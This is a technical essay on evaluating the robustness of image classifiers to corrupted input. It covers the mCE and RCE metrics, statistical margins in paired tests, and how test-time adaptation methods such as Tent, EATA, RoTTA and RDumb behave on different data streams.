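Qwen3-VL-4B comes close to the third case on MMMU-Pro, the exam-level benchmark. It answers 31.5% of questions correctly with images and 24.4% without, a gain of only 7.1 points. Its accuracy across the 133 corrupted settings was on average about half a point higher than on clean images, which gives it a mean RCE of −6.8%, the best of the nine models. It ranks sixth by mCE. Qwen3-VL-30B, which has a visual gain of 17.0 points, ranks second by mCE and seventh by RCE. The smaller model's better RCE is not a good reason to choose it over the larger one, because it gets more questions wrong and has little visual ability for a corruption to damage.

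Dividing by a small gain also magnifies random error. With 532 questions, the 95% margin of error on the 7.1-point gain would be about ±5 points if the scores with and without images were independent. Both runs use the same questions, which probably narrows the margin. Saxena and colleagues describe two settings in which this model's RCE exceeds 100% as "truly adversarial", but the difference between a 7.4-point drop and the 7.1-point gain is fewer than two questions. RCE is much more reliable on MMBench, where every model gains more than 43 points from the images.

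### What averaging hides

An average hides how accuracy changes with severity. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) tests a bird classifier that first detects features people can name and then infers the species from them. With Gaussian noise, its accuracy at severities 1 to 5 is 62%, 54%, 40%, 23% and 9%. The average, 38%, is close to the accuracy at severity 3 but is of little use to someone whose camera usually produces noise at severity 1 or 5.

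Averaging over corruption types can hide changes that cancel out. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that CLIP averages 25.7% accuracy on ImageNet-C, and 25.8% with TDA, a method that adjusts its predictions during use. TDA raises accuracy from 33.0% to 38.8% on pixelated images but lowers it from 13.0% to 9.6% on images with Gaussian noise, so it would help a user with pixelated video but not one with a noisy sensor.

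A user who knows roughly which corruptions to expect can weight them by expected frequency instead of equally. If 70% of the images had changed brightness, 20% were pixelated and 10% had Gaussian noise, plain CLIP's expected accuracy would be about 46%, nearly twice its published average.

The weights in mCE depend on AlexNet's errors. AlexNet's error is much lower on changed brightness than on impulse noise, so one extra percentage point of error on brightness raises a model's mCE 1.6 times as much as one on impulse noise. In relative mCE this ratio is 3.8, because the denominators are the accuracy AlexNet loses to each corruption, 13.0 points for brightness and 48.8 for impulse noise. A single corruption can then distort the result. SqueezeNet, a very small network, has a relative error of 229% on JPEG compression, partly because AlexNet loses only 17 points on it. Without JPEG, SqueezeNet's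 relative mCE would be 110% instead of 118%.

Hendrycks and Dietterich point out that any model can serve as the reference, even one that is always wrong, which would make mCE the plain average error. Every reference gives a usable score, but each one weights the errors differently. *uTHCD-C* (2026), a test on handwritten Tamil characters, divides by the errors of VGG16-BN, while Saxena and colleagues use the least accurate VLM on each benchmark. An mCE of 80% therefore means something different in each of these tests.

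Even on ImageNet-C, "mCE" doesn't always mean the same thing. *CORE-STACK+* (2026) reports an mCE over 19 corruption types, the standard 15 plus the four meant for development, and subtracts the model's clean error from it to measure the loss. If the mCE is a ratio to AlexNet's errors, this subtracts an error rate from a ratio. For AlexNet, it would give a loss of 100 − 43.5 = 56.5, whereas AlexNet's average loss on the standard 15 types is about 35 points.

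Worst-case drop and severe-failure rate show some of what averages hide, but both have weaknesses. The worst-case drop is the largest of 133 measured drops, so it partly reflects chance. If each measured drop had an independent standard error of 1 point, which is about right for a single model on MMMU-Pro, the largest would be around 2.6 points even if no corruption had any effect.

The severe-failure rate depends on clean accuracy because its threshold does. Gemma-3-12B fails severely in 27.1% of settings on MMMU-Pro, where its clean accuracy is 33.0% and the threshold is 3.3 points. On MMBench, where its clean accuracy is 85.3% and the threshold is 8.5 points, it fails severely in only 8.3% of settings. Yet its worst drop is larger on MMBench, at 32.1 points compared with 9.9 on MMMU-Pro. Anyone deciding whether to deploy the model would need to see the individual drops used to calculate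 these rates.

### How large a difference has to be

Since a corruption test gives the model the same items twice, once clean and once corrupted, testers can compare the answers item by item. Let b be the share of items that go from right to wrong and g the share that go from wrong to right. The drop is b − g, and for n items its standard error is approximately

√((b + g) / n).

Items whose result doesn't change add nothing to the numerator. McNemar's test also uses only the items that changed, and checks whether the number that went from right to wrong differs from the number that went from wrong to right by more than chance would explain.

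At high severity on MMMU-Pro, an average of 4.5% of answers went from right to wrong and 2.8% went from wrong to right. Average accuracy therefore fell by 1.7 points. The 95% margin of error for one model is about 2.3 points, so even at that severity a typical result for a single model is compatible with no effect.

Pairing results can reveal differences that comparing two averages would miss. Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, compared two kinds of typing error across 25 combinations of language model and random seed. Hitting a neighbouring key lowered scores by 3.07 points, and hitting an arbitrary key lowered them by 3.61. Treating these as unrelated sets of results gives a t-statistic of about 1.2, well below the 2 or so that researchers usually require. Comparing the two errors within each combination gives 2.37, because anything that makes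 a model or a sample of questions unusually sensitive affects both results. The calculation treats the 25 combinations as independent, but they include only five models, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than 2.37 suggests.

A model's answers can vary between runs on the same input. When Hu and colleagues scored the same clean questions twice, 7.5% of answers flipped between right and wrong, even though they had set their models to always choose the most likely next token, which should remove randomness. The order in which a computer adds numbers can vary between runs, and the tiny rounding differences that result can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely.

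If 15 of 200 answers flip between two identical runs, a corruption that flips 9% of answers has disturbed few beyond those that would have flipped anyway. Accidental flips tend to cancel out in the accuracy drop, but not perfectly. Fifteen flips in 200 questions give a standard error of √15/200, or 1.9 points, so two identical runs could easily differ by 3 points. Averaging 25 independent comparisons shrinks the 95% margin from 3.8 points to about 0.8. A tester can measure the rate of accidental flips just by running the clean test twice, and should do so before attributing a 2-point loss to a corruption.

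Fixing the random seed doesn't remove sampling variance. Saxena and colleagues generate each corruption from a fixed seed and say that their results therefore reflect true model behaviour rather than sampling variance. A fixed seed lets others reproduce the same noisy images, but those images are still one random draw, and the questions are still a sample. All 133 drops are also measured against a single clean run, so if that run scored low by chance, every corruption would look milder. This may partly explain why Qwen3-VL-4B did better than its clean score in 74% of settings on MMMU-Pro.

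This is much less of a problem for ImageNet-C because each setting contains 50,000 images, which keeps the margin of error on a single error rate below half a point. Differences between training runs matter more. In the notes to their public leaderboard, Hendrycks and Dietterich warn that one group's own ResNet-50 had an mCE of 80.6%, compared with the official 76.7%. The group's method reached 74.3%, which is 6.3 points lower than its own ResNet-50 but only 2.4 points lower than the official one.

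Few benchmarks report such variation. *uTHCD-C* does, by training each network on five different splits of the data. EfficientNet's mCE is 0.91 and GoogLeNet's is 0.98, both with a standard deviation of 0.16, so the ranking of these two is uncertain. ConvNeXt's lead, at 0.75 ± 0.03, is much clearer. Some of the spread probably comes from VGG16-BN, because each network's errors are divided by those of VGG16-BN, which therefore scores exactly 1.00 in every split. Comparing EfficientNet and GoogLeNet within each split would test their ranking better than comparing their averages.

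### Whether ImageNet-C still separates strong models

The public leaderboard for ResNet-50, last updated in 2022, shows the mCE falling from 76.7% to 53.6% through better training alone, while clean error stayed at about 24%. Larger models trained on far more images have since gone much lower. *DINOv3* compares several by leaving each model unchanged and training a simple classifier on its output:

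| Model | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 19.6 |
| PEcore | 89.3% | 22.7 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 24.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 30.0 |
| EVA-CLIP | 87.9% | 33.0 |
| Franca | 84.8% | 40.0 |

The results table doesn't show whether the last column is mCE or plain error. If it is mCE, as is usual, DINOv3's plain error under corruption is roughly 15%, about 4 points above its error on clean images. If it is plain error, the gap is 8 points.

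These models' scores span 20 points on ImageNet-C and 4.5 on clean images, so ImageNet-C still separates them better than clean accuracy does. SigLIP 2 is more accurate than DINOv2 on clean images but clearly worse on corrupted ones.

*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless argues that the benchmark has lost much of its value. Models trained on huge collections of web images have already seen many blurred and compressed images, so a good score may come from familiarity with these corruptions rather than an ability to handle new ones. The paper also reports that model scores level off on a version of ImageNet-C with 16 broad classes, such as dog and boat. This finding is weaker evidence because broad classes make the task easier, since confusing two breeds of dog no longer counts as an error. Scores do not level off in the DINOv3 comparison, which uses ImageNet's full list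 of classes.

The replacement test set uses six deliberately artificial distortions, including mosaics built from other pictures and stickers scattered over the object. It has more than 130,000 images, enough for a 3-point difference between models to be statistically significant. An EVA-02 model scores 66.8% on these images and a ConvNeXt model 42.3%, although their accuracies on clean images are close, at 90.1% and 87.6%. The best human participant scored 55.2% on the distorted images.

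The rankings of 40 models on LAION-C and ImageNet-C have a Kendall's tau of 0.66, which means that, ignoring ties, about 83% of model pairs are in the same order on both tests. The comparison excludes models with less than 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, and including them would probably raise the agreement. ImageNet-C remains the more relevant test for someone who expects ordinary blur, noise and compression, since having seen these in training is an advantage. Its scores are weaker evidence about distortions that the developers didn't anticipate and the training data didn't include.

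## Models that update themselves on incoming data

Fog can stay in front of a camera for hours, and a fixed classifier handles the last foggy frame no better than the first. Test-time adaptation (TTA) tries to use the earlier frames to improve predictions on later ones, and most methods do this by combining a few mechanisms.

### Recomputing the statistics of a batch

Each layer of an image network produces many channels, which are grids of numbers that respond to patterns such as edges or fur. ResNet-50 and many other convolutional networks contain batch normalisation layers, which bring every channel to a common scale. Such a layer takes a value z (an "activation"), subtracts the channel's mean μ, divides by its standard deviation σ, and applies a learned scale γ and shift β:

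z′ = γ (z − μ) / σ + β.

During training, a batch normalization layer computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ from the current batch of images. In ordinary use, it applies averages of these values stored from training, which can be wrong for foggy images.

Suppose a channel had mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in training but has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 in a foggy batch, with γ = 1 and β = 0. With the stored statistics, an activation of 2.5 stays at 2.5, a value that was rare in training. With the batch's own statistics, it becomes (2.5 − 2) / 0.5 = 1.0. This describes the activation more accurately, since it is one standard deviation above the batch mean, and later layers were trained on values like it.

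A small batch gives unreliable estimates of μ and σ. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, therefore blended the stored statistics (s) with those of the batch (t), as if N training images and n incoming images had been pooled:

μ = (N μ_s + n μ_t) / (N + n), σ² = (N σ_s² + n σ_t²) / (N + n).

With N = 16, the activation in the example becomes 2.1 for a batch of 8 images and 1.4 for a batch of 64.

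On ImageNet-C, this correction lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) from 76.7% to 71.4% with a single image to adapt to, to 65.0% with eight, and to 62.2% with all 50,000 images of a given corruption and severity. Accuracy over all five severities rose from 39.2% to 50.7%. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reported a rise from 39.2% to 48.7% with the same idea.

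The correction works only if the images in a batch share a corruption. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all corruption types and severities together, ResNet-50's error was 61.1% without adaptation and 60.9% with it. The benefit also disappeared in networks trained on far more data. Adaptation lowered the mCE of a ResNeXt-101 network trained on ImageNet alone from 66.6% to 56.7%. When the same network was first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, its mCE only went from 51.7% to 51.6%, and a larger version got worse, from 45.7% to 47.3%. Training on so many images had probably already made the channel statistics less sensitive to corruption, which left little to correct.

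### Entropy minimisation

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, added a learning step. Their method, also called Tent, treats the model's uncertainty as the quantity to reduce. For a batch of B images and classes c, the loss is the average entropy of the predictions:

L = −(1/B) Σ_i Σ_c p(c | x_i) log p(c | x_i).

Entropy is zero when the model puts all its probability on one class and highest when it spreads the probability evenly. For each batch, Tent recomputes μ and σ and uses them to predict that batch. It then takes one gradient step on γ and β in every normalisation layer, which affects predictions from the next batch onward. γ and β make up less than 1% of the parameters, and the rest stay fixed.

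A case with two classes shows what the gradient step does. Let z now be the score of class A minus the score of class B, so that the probability of A is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The derivative of the entropy H is

dH/dz = −z p (1 − p).

Since p(1 − p) is always positive, the derivative has the opposite sign to z. A step that lowers the entropy therefore raises z if the model gives A the higher probability and lowers it if B has the higher probability. The formula doesn't include the correct label, so Tent strengthens the model's current prediction whether it is right or wrong. The derivative is zero at p = 0.5, largest in magnitude when the model is about 82% confident, and shrinks towards zero as confidence approaches 100%.

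It can still raise accuracy, for two reasons. First, in Wang and colleagues' tests on corrupted images, confident predictions were right more often than uncertain ones. Second, all images share the same γ and β, so a change that makes many correct predictions more confident can also correct some uncertain ones. Corrales and Ríos Insua (2026), in *A probabilistic framework for online test-time adaptation*, state the underlying assumption that inputs form clusters by class and that the boundary between classes should run through the sparse region between clusters. A trained model starts with its boundary roughly in place. Applying the same loss to a model with random parameters would most likely produce nothing useful.

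Sharing parameters across a batch also makes it harder to reduce the loss without learning anything. With a single image, a model can do this by putting all probability on the class it already rates most likely. With a batch, it can still reach zero entropy by confidently giving every image the same class, and models collapse this way on some long or ordered streams.

On ImageNet-C, *Tent* reported an average error of 49.9% for ResNet-50 with recomputed statistics alone and 44.0% with the entropy step added. Schneider and colleagues measured an error of 60.8% for the unadapted network. Together, these figures suggest that about two thirds of the improvement came from recomputing the means and variances and one third from the entropy step.

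### Pseudo-labels, teachers and filters

A pseudo-label is the model's own top prediction, used as if it were the correct answer. The loss for one image is −log p(ŷ | x), where ŷ is the predicted class. Like minimizing entropy, minimizing this loss reinforces the model's existing predictions. In the two-class case, its gradient with respect to z has size 1 − p, where p is the probability of the predicted class. At p = 0.51 that is 0.49, compared with 0.01 for entropy. The gradient is largest on near ties, where the prediction is least reliable, so many methods use only predictions above a confidence threshold.

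Teacher-student methods keep two copies of the model. The teacher's predictions serve as targets for the student, which learns from each batch. The teacher then moves slightly towards the student:

θ_teacher ← m θ_teacher + (1 − m) θ_student,

with m close to 1, so that one bad batch has little influence on later targets. CoTTA, a well-known method of this type, also returns some weights to their original values after each step. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) goes further and never updates the teacher at all. This limits the build-up of errors, at the price of targets that don't improve.

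Some methods leave certain images out of the update. *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* introduced EATA, which skips images with uncertain predictions and images whose predictions resemble the average of those it has already used. It also penalizes moving important parameters far from their starting values. However, a confidence filter does not remove images that the model misclassifies with high confidence, and corruption can produce many such errors.

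### Settings that need labels to choose

*On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared nine methods under the same conditions in a benchmark called TTAB. It found that good settings are very hard to choose without labels, that results vary greatly with the model being adapted, and that no method handles every common kind of shift, even with ideal settings.

The difficulty of choosing settings without labels undermines many published gains. Every method has a learning rate and a number of update steps, and *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) found that final performance depended crucially on both, for every model and method it studied. A researcher can try ten learning rates on ImageNet-C, use the labels to find the best one, and report that result. Someone with a camera in a forest has no labels to choose with, so the researcher's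 figure is an upper limit, and the user may do much worse with the same method.

Using the model's own confidence to choose settings is risky for a method like Tent, which is designed to raise confidence. This approach would select a collapsed model that gives the same answer to every input. *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (Cygert, Sójka and Trzciński, 2024) compared several ways to choose settings without a fully labelled test set. Many worked reasonably well in most scenarios, but the only consistently good ones used some supervision, either a limited number of labelled test images or the original training data. Only one adaptation method was robust to how its settings were chosen. It resets the model to its initial state at every step, so a bad update lasts only one step, but the model also accumulates nothing from the stream.

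*If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* proposes tuning a method's settings on the four corruptions that ImageNet-C reserves for development, then keeping those settings for every other dataset. The paper reports that simple methods can match elaborate ones when tuned well. The rule is a fair way to compare methods, but how useful it is in deployment depends on how closely the development corruptions resemble the real ones.

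Labelling a few images by hand is probably the better safeguard. If one setting is right and the other wrong on 10% of images, 100 labels give a 95% margin of error of about 6 points on the difference in accuracy. That is enough to detect a severe drop in accuracy, but not to choose between two learning rates whose accuracies are 2 points apart.

Another difficulty is that results depend on the starting model. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework* created progressively weaker models by adding random noise to one model's weights, then adapted each of them. Weaker models mostly did worse under the existing methods, in line with TTAB. The heavily pre-trained networks of Schneider and colleagues also gained nothing, so an improvement measured on a plain ResNet-50 is weak evidence that a much weaker or much stronger model would improve.

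### Where updates help and where they harm

*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) breaks the average down by condition. The tests used CIFAR-10-C, which applies the 15 corruptions at five severities to small images in ten classes, giving 75 conditions of 10,000 images each. The model was a convolutional network with batch normalisation, and each method started every condition with a fresh copy of it.

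| | Average gain over source model | Conditions made worse | Brightness, severity 1 | Impulse noise, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch statistics only | +12.17 points | 7 of 75 | −0.79 | +36.65 |
| Tent | +13.29 points | 6 of 75 | −1.14 | +39.88 |
| EATA | +12.25 points | 7 of 75 | −0.89 | +36.88 |

Adaptation reduced accuracy under mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast and focus, where the source model was already at least 90% accurate. Guha Majumdar and Saha suspect that entropy minimisation overshoots when predictions are already good, and they consider recomputing the statistics safer. Their figures only partly support this, because recomputation alone accounted for 0.79 of the 1.14 points of accuracy lost with Tent in the brightness condition. Stored statistics come from the whole training set, so when the data has barely shifted, replacing them with estimates from 200 images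 mostly adds error.

Even so, adaptation was likely to help this network. If a camera produced only those two conditions, in separate batches, Tent would help more than it hurt once severe impulse noise made up more than about 3% of the images. None of the three methods collapsed in a further test on a stream of 256 batches.

EATA "becomes inactive" in this study, meaning that its accuracy differed from that of batch statistics alone by only 0.09 points on average. Guha Majumdar and Saha infer that filtering can hold back adaptation, but one of their settings offers a more specific explanation. Their version of EATA discards an image if its prediction has a cosine similarity above 0.05 to the running average of earlier predictions. With ten equally common classes, a fully confident prediction has a similarity of 1/√10, or 0.32, to an even average, so the filter would reject almost everything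 after the first batch. With a thousand classes, the similarity would be 0.03 and the image would pass. The result probably reflects a threshold unsuited to ten classes and is weak evidence about filters in general. The problem would have been easy to miss without the comparison to batch statistics alone, because EATA's 12-point gain would have seemed to come from its learning step.

Results are much less favourable for vision transformers, which have replaced convolutional networks in many systems. They normalise each image by its own statistics, so they have no stored batch statistics for Tent to replace, and Tent can apply only its entropy step. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation*, tested eight methods on a standard vision transformer. On CIFAR-100-C, which has 100 classes, the unadapted model's average error at severity 5 was 41.9%. Tent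 raised it to 44.2% with batches of 16 images and to 62.7% with single images.

Tent's results for individual corruptions, with batches of 16, follow the pattern that the entropy formula predicts:

| Corruption | Error without adaptation | Error with Tent |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 32.0% | 16.3% |
| Pixelation | 39.7% | 26.8% |
| Motion blur | 32.6% | 22.1% |
| Contrast | 60.3% | 85.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 76.1% | 92.0% |
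| Impulse noise | 76.9% | 97.1% |

The unadapted model was wrong more than 60% of the time on five of the 15 corruptions, and Tent, which strengthens the model's existing predictions, increased the error on all five. On the other ten, the unadapted model's error was below 40%, and Tent reduced it on nine.

Batch normalisation may explain why this result differs from the CIFAR-10-C study, in which Tent gained most where the source model was weakest. Under severe impulse noise, recomputing the normalisation statistics alone raised the convolutional network's accuracy from 27% to 64%, so most of the predictions that the entropy step then strengthened were correct. The vision transformer had no such first step and started from 23%. This explanation is an inference, because the two studies also differ in number of classes, batch size and training. Measuring accuracy just before the entropy step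 would be an easy way to test it.

Part of the damage may come from the learning rate. On small images, *Tent* used a rate of 0.001 with batches of 128, and it reduces the rate in proportion to batch size. The transformer benchmark lists a single rate of 0.001. If it used that rate for every batch size, Tent's steps were, by its own rule, 8 times too large with batches of 16 and 128 times too large with single images.

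Some newer methods did better. ROID, which gives more weight to images with confident and varied predictions and keeps blending the original model's parameters back in, reduced the error on CIFAR-100-C to 31.8% with batches of 16. With single images its error was 99.0%, the same as random guessing among 100 classes. RoTTA, which learns from a stored, class-balanced selection of recent inputs, had an error of 41.3% at both batch sizes. It was the only one of the eight methods that beat the unadapted model at both sizes, by about half a point. A system that must process each frame as it arrives would have gained almost nothing from these methods as tested.

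### Adapting vision-language models

CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with short texts such as "a photo of a dog", so it can be adapted without changing the image network. Test-time prompt tuning (TPT) makes 64 altered views of one image, keeps those with confident predictions, and adjusts the text prompt to lower the entropy of their average prediction. It then resets the prompt for the next image. Other methods retain information from earlier images, for example by storing the features of those that received confident predictions.

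Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress?*, re-ran 15 such methods under the same conditions. On ten datasets of specialised categories such as flowers, cars and aircraft, a small CLIP model averaged 55.8% accuracy, and TPT, a 2022 method, raised this to 57.8%. None of the later single-image methods tested beat TPT. ECALP, the best of the methods that keep learning as the stream arrives, reached 59.4%. On SigLIP, a newer model similar to CLIP, TPT raised accuracy by 0.2 points from 73.9%, and the other six methods tested lowered it.

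Gains were larger on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs selected because they fool classifiers. A method called ZERO raised SigLIP's accuracy there from 45.1% to 61.8%. ZERO takes a vote among the model's confident predictions on several views of each image. It changes no parameters, so the gain did not come from learning on the stream. The benchmark does not include the corrupted images of ImageNet-C, so these gains may not carry over to corrupted input.

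Adaptation also made the models' confidence less reliable. Expected calibration error measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, averaged over groups of predictions with similar confidence. On the specialised datasets it was 5.7% for plain CLIP, 11.3% with TPT and 32.2% with ECALP, the most accurate method. Sheng and colleagues attribute the increase to overconfidence, and methods that minimise entropy directly push the model towards confident predictions. A system that passes uncertain cases to a person could lose more from poor confidence estimates than it gains from 2 or 3 points of accuracy.

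### What the score describes

A fixed model's accuracy describes a single set of weights. If a model updates its weights after every batch, its score is an average over many sets of weights, and none of them need have that accuracy. Suppose a model updating itself on foggy images gets 60% of the first thousand right, 70% of the second thousand and 80% of the third. Its score is 70%, but the final weights might get 80% on images with the same fog and far less on clear ones.

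Even without any learning, a model that recomputes batch statistics can give the same picture of a deer different labels, depending on which other pictures are in the batch. Schneider and colleagues note that a network's decisions are deterministic when it uses stored statistics instead.

The score therefore describes a source model combined with an update rule and its settings, run at a given batch size on a particular sequence of inputs. Corrales and Ríos Insua add that it also matters whether the system answers before or after adapting to the current input. Adapting first leaks no labels, since the system never receives any. They compare adapting first to transductive learning, which aims to label the particular inputs at hand and not necessarily to find a rule that holds for all inputs. On this view, a high score can show real success on that stream without being evidence of a better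 general classifier.

An early mistake by a self-updating model can affect thousands of later answers, so a test on 50,000 images, which would give a precise score for a fixed model, amounts to a single run. Estimating the uncertainty in the score takes several runs on different streams. The transformer benchmark and the CIFAR-10-C study both reset the model before each corruption. This makes the runs more comparable, but the score then describes a system that has some way of detecting when the conditions have changed.

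*Beyond Update Counts* (2026) recommends that evaluations report the updates completed before each scored answer, in order, along with the update mechanism, its configuration and the times of measurement. It also recommends separate results for what a system has learned and what it retains after later updates. For the foggy camera, that would mean saving copies of the model at several points along the stream and testing each copy on the same set of labelled images, both foggy and clear. Each copy is fixed, so its score can be interpreted like that of any other fixed model. A user could go back to an earlier copy if a later one turned out to be worse.

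## How the order and length of the stream change the result

The accuracy of CoTTA, the teacher-student method that returns some weights to their original values after each step, depends heavily on the stream. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* tested it on a ResNet-50 with batches of 64 images. CoTTA reached 36.8% accuracy on the ImageNet-C corruptions in sequence, 52.8% when the same sequence repeated 20 times, and 8.3% on a very long stream in which corruptions slowly replaced one another. The source model scored between 16.8% and 18.0% on all three streams, so CoTTA roughly doubled its accuracy on the first, tripled it on the second and halved it on the third.

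### Kinds of stream

| Stream | What it assumes | At the wildlife camera |
|---|---|---|
| One corruption in shuffled order, then a reset | Conditions hold still, and something tells the system when they change | Fog all week, and a restart when it lifts |
| Corruptions in sequence, no reset | Conditions change abruptly | Fog on Monday, frost on the lens on Tuesday |
| Gradual change | One condition fades into the next | Fog thins as snow begins |
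| Mixed corruptions | Neighbouring images can have different corruptions | One model serves many cameras |
| Runs of the same class | Neighbouring images show the same thing | A deer grazes in view for minutes |
| Recurring conditions | Earlier conditions come back | Night follows day |
| One image at a time | The model answers and updates on each image alone | The system handles each frame as it arrives |

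The first row describes episodic evaluation, and testing on streams without resets is called continual evaluation. A real camera's stream combines conditions from several rows, but most tests include only one or two.

### Runs of the same class

Methods that recompute batch statistics need a mixture of classes in each batch. Suppose one channel of a network responds to antlers, outputting about 4 for deer and 0 for other animals. In a batch of 64 pictures with 8 deer, the channel's mean is 0.5 and its standard deviation is about 1.3. Normalisation then gives the deer about 2.6 and the other animals about −0.4, so later layers can easily separate the two groups.

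Now a grazing deer appears in all 64 frames. The mean is 4, so normalisation subtracts 4 and leaves values around 0, which removes the feature that identifies the animal. Dividing by a small standard deviation then magnifies the small differences that remain between frames, such as a turn of the head.

Yuan, Xie and Li, in *Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Scenarios* (2023), designed a "practical" protocol that includes such runs. Corruptions follow one another at severity 5 without resets, and a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to draw random proportions, determines how strongly the classes bunch together. Its parameter δ is 0.1 in the main tests, and smaller values give longer runs. These are the error rates on CIFAR-10-C with batches of 64:

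| | All 15 corruptions | Brightness only |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 43.5% | 9.3% |
| Batch statistics only | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Tent | 86.0% | 87.4% |
| CoTTA | 83.2% | 82.6% |
| LAME | 39.5% | 5.4% |
| RoTTA | 25.2% | 11.2% |

The brightness column suggests that the class runs cause most of the added error. The source model's error under changed brightness is only 9.3%, so there is little to correct, yet recomputing the statistics raises it to 71.0%. On a shuffled stream, *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework* measured an average error of only 20.8% for batch statistics alone, with the same kind of network and the same batch size.

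Runs of images from the same class can also help. LAME keeps the model's parameters unchanged and adjusts its predictions by spreading labels between related images, which works better when neighbouring images share a class.

Yuan and colleagues' method, RoTTA, normalises with slow running averages instead of the current batch's statistics. It learns from a memory of up to 64 recent images, balanced by predicted class, and uses a slowly changing teacher model. Error was 25.2% with all three parts in place. It rose to 75.4% with ordinary batch statistics, to 47.1% without the memory, and to 78.2% when plain entropy minimisation replaced the teacher-student training.

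### Video frames

A run of deer images in this protocol contains different photographs, whereas a video shows the same deer repeatedly. Alhuwaider, Alfarra and colleagues (2025) imitated video in *ADVMEM* by duplicating images within each batch of CIFAR-10-C. RoTTA's error rose from 27.6% to 66.8%, while the source model's stayed at 44.1%. RoTTA's class-balanced memory probably helps little when its examples of each class are copies of one picture.

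The next test uses tracklets, which are sequences of image crops that follow one object through a video. The dataset has about 23,000 objects in 21 classes and 220,000 images. That is fewer than ten images per object, so a batch of 64 images shows about seven objects. The table gives average error under severity-5 corruptions, each tested separately. SHOT-IM is a method that makes individual predictions confident while keeping them varied overall.

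| | Tent | SHOT-IM | RoTTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single frames, shuffled | 46.8% | 39.3% | 53.4% |
| Whole tracklets, random order | 94.0% | 94.7% | 51.3% |
| Whole tracklets, bunched by class | 94.0% | 95.1% | 79.3% |

The source model's error on single frames was 62.4%. Random guessing among 21 equally common classes would give about 95%, so after adapting, Tent and SHOT-IM were at about chance level on tracklets. Some of the harm may come from the extra updates as well as the repeated frames, because the shuffled stream takes only one frame from each tracklet and is about a tenth as long.

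*ADVMEM* proposes filling the memory before the stream starts. The method alters random noise until the model assigns it to a chosen class, and repeats this until the memory is full. On tracklets in random order, this cut the error of SHOT-IM with a memory from 93.4% to 48.9% but did not help RoTTA. On tracklets grouped by class, it cut RoTTA's error from 79.3% to 75.5%, which is still much higher than the source model's error on single frames.

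### Continually Changing Corruptions

The usual continual test on ImageNet-C joins the 15 corruptions at severity 5 into one stream of 750,000 images. Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, considered this stream too short to reveal every collapse. It also switches corruptions abruptly, and some corruptions are much harder than others, which makes a gradual decline difficult to see. Their replacement, Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), keeps difficulty nearly constant while the corruptions change. They generated it as follows:

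1. They divided the severity scale from 0 to 5 into steps of 0.25, and applied two corruptions to each image, one after the other.
2. They measured a ResNet-50's accuracy on 5,000 photographs for every ordered pair of corruptions at every combination of levels. With 210 pairs and 441 combinations, this took 463 million corrupted images.
3. They chose a target accuracy of 34% (Easy), 17% (Medium) or 2% (Hard), and started with one corruption at about that difficulty. Each step either weakens this corruption by 0.25 or strengthens the next one by 0.25, along the path that keeps average accuracy closest to the target.
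4. At each step they drew 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set, cropped and flipped them at random, and corrupted them. When the old corruption reaches zero, the new one starts to give way to a third.

Each stream has 7.5 million images, or about 117,000 batches of 64. There are 27 streams, one for each combination of three difficulties, three speeds and three random orders. In the Medium streams, the transition from one corruption to another takes 34 steps on average, or about 34,000 images at the fastest speed. The validation set has 50,000 photographs, so each appears about 150 times per stream, with varying crops and corruptions.

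### Periodic resets

RDumb is also the name of the method that Press and colleagues propose. It runs ETA, which is EATA without the penalty for moving away from the original weights, and restores the source model every 1,000 batches. The table shows accuracy for a ResNet-50, averaged over whole streams:

| | ImageNet-C in sequence | CCC Easy | CCC Medium | CCC Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
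| Batch statistics only | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

Every earlier method that learns from the stream, except EATA, did worse than the source model on at least two of the three CCC difficulties. Using batch statistics alone also beat the source model, but that method carries nothing over from earlier batches, so errors cannot build up. EATA's success depended on the network. With a vision transformer on CCC Medium, it scored 38.5%, below both the source model (42.0%) and RDumb (50.2%).

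On CCC Medium, RDumb beat EATA or came within half a point of it on all nine networks tested. Resetting doesn't always improve on the source model, though. On CCC Hard with a Swin transformer, RDumb scored 8.0% and the source model 9.3%.

Length alone doesn't explain why ETA collapses on CCC but not on the older stream. If ETA's accuracy on the Medium streams began near EATA's 35%, its average of 1.1% means that it collapsed within about the first 3% of the stream, or roughly 230,000 images. The older stream is about three times as long as that, and ETA averaged 43.8% on it. The gradual transitions, the paired corruptions or the steady difficulty must matter too, and testing them one at a time would show which.

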